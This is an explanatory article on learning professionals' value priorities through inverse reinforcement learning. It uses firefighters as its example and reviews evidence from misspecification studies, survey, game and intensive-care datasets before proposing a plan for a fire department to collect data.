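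"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" finds that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Explaining a firefighter's behavior as habit takes little more than a description of the policy itself. A firefighter who wants to be unprofessional but acts against that desire is about as simple to describe as one who wants to be professional and acts accordingly, because the two descriptions differ only by a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner.

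A realistic account of a person is probably more complex than these, since it has to include how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that this part of their argument is mostly qualitative. The results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and there is no settled definition of "reasonable" here.

They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. They argue that people can agree about one another's motives because people already share such assumptions.

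The methods for learning professional priorities rely on several assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude agents who prefer to demote a value, such as a firefighter who wants to be unprofessional, an assumption few fire services would reject. Comparisons by instructors add a different kind of evidence, but answering a question is also behaviour, and using the answers means assuming that instructors are honest and competent. A department should write these assumptions down and decide whether it accepts them, because no amount of data would expose a mistake in them.

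### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

Researchers assume that people are approximately rational and hope that a small error in this assumption causes only a small error in the inferred reward. The size of the resulting error depends on the model of behavior. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares three such models. The model in which experts always act optimally is not robust to any misspecification. Boltzmann rationality, under which people take better actions exponentially more often, is robust to many kinds. The maximum-entropy model, which also assumes that people allow for their own future randomness, is between the two.

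Skalse and Abate find that, under all three, even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This matters in practice because nearly all of these methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, and a large body of behavioural research suggests that they do not.

For the firefighter who chose the quick rescue at eight of ten fires, the estimated weight on professionalism was 0.21 with a discount factor of 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the published scores give a weight of 0.05 for the same ten choices.

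The estimate is also sensitive to how consistent the firefighter is. If $\beta$ stands for consistency, with 1 as the value assumed originally, the weight has to satisfy

$$\beta\,(2.06-3.24w_1)=\ln 4.$$

| Assumed consistency | Estimated weight on professionalism |
|---|---|
| Half ($\beta=0.5$) | −0.22 |
| Original ($\beta=1$) | 0.21 |
| Double ($\beta=2$) | 0.42 |
| Nearly perfect (very large $\beta$) | close to 0.64 |

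A negative weight would mean that the firefighter tries to be unprofessional, which the method doesn't allow, so this result suggests that the assumed consistency is too low. At that level, even a firefighter who cared only about proximity would choose the quick rescue just 74% of the time. A wrong consistency in the other rows would go unnoticed, because any value above about 0.67 leads to a permissible weight and all of these weights fit the record equally well. Without independent knowledge of the firefighter's consistency, the ten choices show only that the weight is between 0 and 0.64.

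Choices at a different fire can, in principle, separate the explanations. At the moderate fire with good visibility, a firefighter with the original consistency and a weight of 0.21 would evacuate first 68% of the time, while one with double the consistency and a weight of 0.42 would do so 57% of the time. That gap would reach twice its standard error after roughly 75 such fires, and few individual records are long enough for this check.

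Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study in which Chan and colleagues confirmed that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors, but also found that the errors shrink as the models improve. A department could at least repeat its analysis with several discount factors and levels of consistency, and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

### Do fire commanders compare options?

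Every model in the previous section treats a choice as the result of comparing options. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about real incidents and found that they rarely compared options. A commander recognised a familiar type of situation, thought of a response that usually worked, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. If experts decide this way, priority weights may not describe any part of how they think.

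Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require the model only to reproduce the outcomes of deliberation, so it need not assume that a commander calculates a weighted sum. This is reasonable for familiar fires, where years of experience may have taught the commander responses that fit their priorities well. A weighted sum could then predict those responses.

The reply is weaker when a commander takes the first plan that is good enough. Suppose a commander accepts any plan with a weighted score of at least 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1. The quick rescue meets this standard whatever the weights, so an observer learns nothing about them when the commander chooses it. The cautious protocol meets it when the weight on professionalism is at least about 0.46, but an observer who assumed the commander had compared every plan would infer a weight of at least 0.64. Two commanders with the same weights could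 therefore choose differently because they thought of the plans in a different order, and the observer would mistake this for a difference in priorities.

The two accounts also differ when conditions change. After a department buys thermal cameras, a commander who compares options should soon stop pausing to assess, while one who relies on recognition may keep pausing until they have seen enough fires with the new equipment. The department could check which happens. If most commanders keep pausing for months, a weighted sum describes their habits and will predict badly after each change.

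How much this matters depends on the purpose. A planner for training software needs a reward that leads to good decisions, whether or not it matches the expert's reasoning. But a supervisor who tells a firefighter that they care too little about safety is making a claim about that person, and a model that only reproduces outcomes is not enough to support it. Osman and colleagues point out that stress can impair awareness and trigger biases, and that people who understand their organisation's values may still fail to apply them under pressure. A firefighter in that position may need more practice rather than different priorities.

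### Shortcuts and shortages

Another objection is that practice differs from the code for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. Crews take shortcuts and work with missing equipment and too few people. A learner that treats their behaviour as a guide to the profession's norms would learn to do the same.

Shortages are the easier problem, because they can be included in the description of the situation. Suppose a crew goes straight in because nobody is free to assess the scene. If the model wrongly includes the cautious protocol among the options, the learner will conclude that the crew's weight on professionalism is below 0.64, even though a choice made without that option is no evidence of this. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference. Incident records should therefore include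 who and what was available, as well as what the crew did.

Sanctions can mislead a learner. A firefighter may follow the rules only because a superior is watching. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that the transition function can include the chance that someone detects and punishes a violation. If the modeller leaves out that chance, the learner will mistake fear of punishment for a commitment to professionalism.

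Shortcuts are harder to handle. Pairwise comparisons help because they define a value separately from what people do. If instructors judge that skipping the assessment is less professional, skipping it gets a low professionalism score even when the whole crew does it. The learner then infers that the crew gives professionalism a low weight, which a chief can see and dispute. A learner without separate values would infer only that skipping the assessment earns a high reward.

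This works only if the instructors don't share the habit. Instructors who have skipped the assessment for twenty years may no longer consider that a lapse. A rule from the written code can still exclude the shortcut, if the code contains one, but enforcing it will also rule out justified departures. Osman and colleagues mention "noble cause corruption", in which people break rules for what they see as a greater good. Records alone don't show whether a case is this or a justified exception, so someone has to review such cases before they go into the training data.

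### Tests that share the learner's assumptions

Most of the good results for these methods come from simulated experts who behave as the learner assumes. The six simulated firefighters did, and Peschl and colleagues used an assumed true reward to produce both the demonstrations and the answers to their program's queries.

Such tests help find programming errors and check whether the data could determine the answer at all. Bad results are especially informative. When the learner in Roadworld failed to recover the weights of drivers who behaved exactly as assumed, there was little reason to expect better from real drivers on the same roads. A good result is weaker evidence because the test includes no one who chooses differently. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions.

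A fairer simulation would give the expert and the learner different models. Suppose a firefighter has a weight of 0.30 on professionalism and a discount factor of 0.9, and chooses between the cautious protocol and the quick rescue with the original level of consistency. This firefighter picks the quick rescue at 62% of fires. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.7 would estimate the weight at 0.49, even with unlimited data. It would still reproduce the 62% exactly, so comparing its behaviour with the firefighter's at these fires would not reveal the error.

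## Finding data from real professionals

Neither the firefighter studies nor MORAL tested a learner on data from real professionals. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that their main aim for future work is to find a real-world domain with enough suitable data. They have tried a related method on real single decisions, but have yet to test any method on real sequences of decisions.

They conjecture that demonstrations will be fairly easy to get, because one only has to observe people acting on their values. Osman and colleagues report that behavioural data in firefighting are often scarce or difficult to collect, so they asked experts to specify the values by hand. The conjecture is reasonable for drivers, since a phone can log every turn they take, but much less convincing for firefighters working in smoke.

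### Why the records are thin

Serious fires are rare. By the earlier estimate, telling apart two officers with professionalism weights of 0.4 and 0.6 takes about 160 recorded incidents from each. An officer who attended ten such fires a year would need 16 years to reach that number, and their priorities could easily change in that time.

Records of real fires are incomplete. A report typically describes what the crew did and how the fire ended, but it seldom lists the other actions the officer considered or the ones a blocked stairwell ruled out. A modeller who needs those alternatives has to guess them.

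Nobody can know what would have happened if an officer had chosen differently. If a brigade never enters a severe fire without ready equipment, its records hold no evidence about how often such an entry ends in injury. That risk was a known rule in the simulation, but a real department would have to estimate it, and even small errors in the estimate can badly distort the inferred reward. Comparing the results of different officers doesn't solve this, because the most experienced officers may get the worst fires. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about hospitals, which do not assign patients to clinicians at random.

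Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the expense of asking experts as a drawback of learning groundings from comparisons, since every comparison takes some of an expert's time. They also warn that trajectories and preferences may count as sensitive data. Removing names gives little protection in a small fire brigade, where the date of a fatal fire is enough to identify the crew. People who think a record could be used against them also have a reason to describe their actions as closer to standard practice than they were.

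*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study about healthcare, gives two requirements for inverse reinforcement learning on clinical records. The clinicians' behaviour must reflect a coherent reward, and the records must cover enough of their decisions. The second is much easier to meet for routine work than for emergencies.

### Train passengers and their values

Single choices are the easiest real data to collect. In a Swiss survey, 388 people chose between two train routes nine times each, which gave 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* explains the choices with three values: comfort, saving time and saving money.

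The learned value system reproduced 80.7% of a typical person's choices with everyone in one group, and 84.5% with three groups. The difference is about one more correct choice for every three people, and some of it is automatic because the algorithm puts each person in whichever group fits best. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| People in group | Weight on time | Weight on money | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
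|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The best evidence that the groups are meaningful is that they differ on facts the algorithm never used. In the time-saving group, 23% of people were travelling on business, compared with 9% overall. People in the money-saving group had incomes 9% below the average and were nearly twice as likely to be on a shopping trip. A fire service could similarly check whether groups inferred from behaviour correspond to stations, years of service or training courses.

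The grounding is less convincing because the researchers judged comfort by a rule instead of asking passengers. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where this rule gave no answer, they let the network determine which route was more comfortable. The single-group model put 99% of its weight on comfort, and the researchers suggest that this freedom may be the reason. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever passengers preferred. A fire service would run the same risk if it left the hard cases of professionalism undefined.

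These choices were also survey answers, so nobody had to take the train they chose. No choice affected the next one, so the study doesn't test whether a learner can handle people who plan ahead.

### Players in a shared kitchen

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) collected sequences of actions from members of the public. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant controlled a chef who earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered. A bot controlled a second chef, though participants did not know this.

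One side of the kitchen was much closer to the onions. The chef there could put an onion on a bridge for the other chef, but that left less time for their own soups. Participants played three 60-second rounds. They had the easier side in the first and third rounds. In the second, they had the harder side, and a bot chosen at random to be either helpful or selfish had the easier one.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from each group's play. They report that agents trained on these rewards reproduced each group's average altruism, and that the learning carried over to changed versions of the game and to a new task involving altruism.

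This result shows that inverse reinforcement learning can detect a difference between groups from a few minutes of play per person, but it is much weaker evidence about individuals. The standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) were larger than the averages, so the two groups overlapped heavily. A fire service could perhaps compare two brigades this way, but it could not infer an officer's priorities from their brigade.

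Participants whom the bot had helped in the second round shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first, while the others showed no significant change. One minute with a generous partner was enough to alter the behaviour from which the learner infers a reward. This complicates collecting demonstrations from professionals, because a firefighter's choices in an exercise may likewise depend on how the previous crew member behaved.

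### Simulated search and rescue

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) used simulated teams in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, a study of search and rescue, which sounds closer to firefighting. They generated 16 trajectories of 25 steps with two programs, a medic and an explorer. They chose simulated agents because a real person's true reward can't be observed directly, and they name human data as the natural next step.

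The study is still useful for planning how to record a real crew. Both agents had to stand in the same place to evacuate a victim, so the medic often had to wait for the explorer. The medic's true weights were 0.63 for evacuating and 0.03 for waiting. When the learner had to work out the explorer's goals from a set of plausible profiles, it inferred 0.28 for evacuating and 0.26 for waiting. Its medic evacuated nearly as many victims as the original, but someone reading the weights would conclude that the medic valued waiting almost as much as evacuating.

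The same mistake is possible in a fire crew, where one person may pause only because of a colleague. The learner's assumptions about what teammates expect of each other also matter. When Wu and colleagues made the learner assume that each agent expected the other to have opposite goals, the weights never converged. A record of one firefighter's actions is therefore incomplete unless it also covers what the rest of the crew did and what they told each other.

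### What intensive-care records show

Intensive care comes closest to providing data on long sequences of real professional decisions, because hospitals routinely log vital signs and treatments. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what clinicians are optimising for when they treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with drugs that raise blood pressure. The paper suggests that the results could also show whether clinicians' actual goals match their stated goals.

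In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when clinicians take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. They started with 8,860 adult admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of records from a Boston hospital. Each ten-minute step had eight possible actions, which combined having the ventilator on or off with four levels of the sedative propofol.

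As in the two-stage method for firefighters, they fixed the parts of the reward first and then learned only the weights. Some parts reward stable breathing, heart rate and blood acidity. Others reward taking a patient off the ventilator successfully, or penalise doing so when oxygen measurements are outside set limits. They first tried to find weights that would reproduce the clinicians' average total for each part, but this method never converged. They attributed the failure to parts tied to the length of a patient's stay, which also depends on factors such as bed shortages. A Bayesian method, which judges weights by how well they explain individual actions, avoided this problem.

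Yu and colleagues concluded that clinicians pay more attention to physiological stability than to the oxygen criteria. To check the inferred weights, they trained a policy on them and compared its decisions, and those of policies trained on fixed weights, with the clinicians' own. This comparison tests only whether a policy behaves like the clinicians.

There is also a more specific reason for doubt, which is that clinicians in Philadelphia helped write the reward, but the decisions came from Boston. If the Boston clinicians grounded the norm in different oxygen limits, they would appear to ignore Philadelphia's limits, and the learner would wrongly infer that they gave oxygen a low priority.

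How the data is prepared may matter too. Yu and colleagues excluded patients who were on a ventilator for less than 24 hours or were not successfully discharged, so the training data included few of the hardest decisions. They also fitted curves through each patient's measurements to get a value every ten minutes, although staff measured blood acidity only once every several hours. Their method therefore explains decisions using numbers that the clinicians may never have seen.

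### When clinicians depart from the consensus

Bovenzi and colleagues tried to deal with mistakes in the records. They used data on 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis from a later version of the same database, and sorted the measurements into 200 typical states for each condition. They estimated a reward for each state with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, removed the half of the trajectories that departed furthest from the best actions under that reward, and fitted a new reward to the rest.

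For low blood pressure, patients in the states with the highest rewards were nearly fully alert. Patients in the states with the lowest rewards had signs of poor circulation and liver damage, and these signs became stronger after the pruning. These rewards make medical sense, but they mostly show which patients are sickest. They don't show how much weight a patient's comfort should get relative to their chance of survival, for example, which is what a priority weight would express.

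The sepsis results are harder to believe. Even in the highest-reward states, patients were breathing 97% oxygen on average, and 100% after pruning. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and no clinician wants a patient to need pure oxygen. The lowest-reward states also averaged above 90%, which suggests a problem with the recorded values or with how the researchers filled in missing ones.

The pruned cases also showed no association with death in hospital for either condition, though Bovenzi and colleagues rightly say that death is a crude measure of care. Pruned trajectories did tend to end in worse states, but "worse" meant a lower learned reward, so this check is partly circular. There is little independent evidence that the removed treatments were poor rather than just unusual.

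The method assumes that the consensus is right, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Under their reward, Black patients with low blood pressure would gain more from consensus treatment than White patients would. The introduction attributes this difference to sepsis, but the detailed results report it for low blood pressure. The difference could indicate unequal care if the consensus is a good standard. In a fire service where most crews skip the assessment, the same pruning would discard the few crews that still do it.

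### Reasons that never enter the record

An unusual decision may be correct for a reason that nobody wrote down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two treatments. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, B is best for everyone else, and doctors always choose correctly. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, B looks better for every patient, and the quarter of decisions that chose A look like mistakes.

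A maximum-entropy learner would give B a lead of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ for every patient. It would reproduce the overall split of 75 to 25 exactly but predict the wrong treatment for three quarters of the patients with low blood pressure. More records with the same omission would not improve its predictions.

The paper's method estimates how much information might be missing. It first fits an ordinary reward $r_\theta$ to the record and freezes it. It then looks for the smallest adjustments $z_n$, one per patient, that make the doctors' actions look nearly optimal:

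$$\min_{z}\sum_n\lVert z_n\rVert\quad\text{so that}\quad\sum_{n,t}\text{mismatch}\bigl(a_{nt},\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\bigr)\le\zeta.$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is what the record shows about patient $n$ at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the doctor's action, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the researcher will tolerate. Large adjustments suggest something important is missing but don't identify it. The method assumes the doctors acted well, so it would treat a real lapse as missing information too.

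*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) offers another way to look for this problem. Physicians may act on wishes that patients tell them but nobody records, and staff who screen child welfare calls hear details that are not in the algorithm's data. If the recorded facts predict the experts' decisions almost perfectly in some cases, unrecorded facts are not driving those decisions.

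Cases where professionals all agree reveal little about their priorities, because a unanimous choice usually fits a wide range of weights. Divided cases are more informative, but they are also where a choice is most likely to have a reason the data doesn't show.

Written notes might supply some of the reasons behind professionals' decisions. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns a reward from preferences drawn from clinicians' narratives. A fire officer's account could be used the same way, but an officer writing after the event knows how it ended and may describe a lucky gamble as sound judgement.

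Ambulance dispatch logs could be useful if they listed the free vehicles and their positions, because they would then include the options the dispatcher turned down. They would also need to include the content of the call. Triage choices, such as which of two patients gets the last bed, are more like the train survey and could be studied with the same method.

### Choices in a training simulator

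A simulator could solve several of these problems. It logs every action and the options available at the time, and it can present the same fire to fifty people. Trainers can also repeat a dangerous situation without anyone getting hurt. Osman and colleagues propose scenarios that branch on the trainee's decisions and include surprises such as equipment failure or a structural collapse. They suggest building these scenarios around moments when professionalism and proximity conflict.

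The researchers have implemented the framework and run simulated firefighters through it, but have not yet tried it in real training. They hope to test it with the Catalan Fire Brigade.

We don't know whether people make the same choices in a simulator as they would at a real fire. Osman and colleagues cite substantial evidence that simulation improves technical skills and decision-making in surgery and aviation. But training can improve people's skills even if their choices in the simulator differ from their choices at work. Trainees can't get burned in a simulator, so they may take more risks. They also know that an instructor is watching, so they may follow procedure more closely. We can't assume that these two effects cancel out.

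A menu of five actions may also change an officer's choice by showing options the officer would not have thought of in a smoky corridor. The current scenario has only one firefighter, so it leaves out the colleagues and orders that shape most decisions.

The simulator is mainly for training, so trainees learn after each run how well their actions agreed with the organisation's values and which alternatives would have agreed better. Their later runs therefore partly reflect how well they absorbed the feedback. The kitchen game suggests that behaviour can change within minutes, so a department that wants to learn existing priorities should use runs recorded before any feedback.

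Even biased simulator data could answer some questions. If the lack of danger lowers everyone's weight on professionalism by about the same amount, the order of colleagues from most to least cautious won't change. The department could then compare groups, but it should not write the simulated weights into a protocol.

### A plan for collecting the data

A department could start by studying professionalism and proximity in one type of residential fire. It would need separate data for the grounding and the weights, preferably from different people, so that one person's idiosyncrasies don't affect both.

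| Purpose | Data | From whom | Held back for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Comparisons of short clips on one value at a time | 20 instructors and experienced officers | All answers from 4 of them, and the clips they judge |
| Weights | 30 simulated incidents each, before any feedback | 60 serving firefighters from several stations | Some kinds of fire, and all runs by 12 firefighters |
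| Check against practice | Real incidents with a structured debrief | Officers who agree to take part | Every incident |

Each of the 20 judges could make 120 comparisons in about an hour, at half a minute each. If a tenth of the 2,400 answers are repeats and three people judge every pair, the answers cover 720 pairs, or 360 for each value. That is far above the theoretical minimum, which assumes perfect answers, but far below the 10,000 pairs in the simulated test. A formula with perhaps a dozen features would therefore be safer than a large neural network.

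Many of the pairs of clips should differ in a single debatable step. Judges should be able to say how much better one clip is, or that the two are incomparable. The department might include some residents for proximity.

The repeated pairs can be used to estimate the highest accuracy a grounding could reach. Suppose judges give the same answer to 85% of the pairs they see twice. If the two answers are independent, each judge gives their usual answer at most about 92% of the time, because $0.92^2+0.08^2\approx 0.85$. A grounding that agrees with 90% of held-back answers would then be close to the maximum.

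To estimate the weights, the simulated fires should include situations where cautious and bold firefighters would act differently. Thirty incidents at ten minutes each would take five hours per person. By the earlier rough formula, the standard error for one firefighter would be about 0.16, which is too large to tell a weight of 0.4 from one of 0.6. If the firefighters' true weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over all 60 would have a standard error of about 0.03. The department could learn about its overall balance and perhaps about large groups, but would have no basis for judging individuals.

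This estimate should exclude absolute prohibitions. For the rest, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends making sensitivity to the reward definition a primary analysis. If a small change in how the department scores professionalism leads to a very different protocol, the department should settle the definition before collecting more runs.

After a real incident, an interviewer should ask the officer what they could see, what they knew about the people inside, which options they considered, and why they rejected the ones they didn't choose. The interviewer should also record which staff and equipment were available, and keep a copy of the radio traffic to check the officer's memory. The interviews work only if they are voluntary and separate from discipline. Only a few people outside the officer's chain of command should have access to the records.

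The department should split the data into training and test sets by person, incident and kind of fire, never by individual step. Two steps from the same rescue are so similar that a learner could do well on one by memorizing the other. At least one test scenario should change how the firefighters work, for instance by adding thermal cameras.

Before anyone looks at the data from real incidents, the researchers should write down what the model predicts in each kind of situation. They should compare its predictions with those of simple alternatives, such as equal weights, the written protocol and a model trained to imitate the simulator runs. With 100 real decisions, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test could detect a large advantage over these alternatives but not a small one. If the inferred weights predict new simulator runs well but predict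 decisions at real fires no better than the written protocol does, the department can still use them to design exercises, but it should not treat them as its firefighters' priorities.
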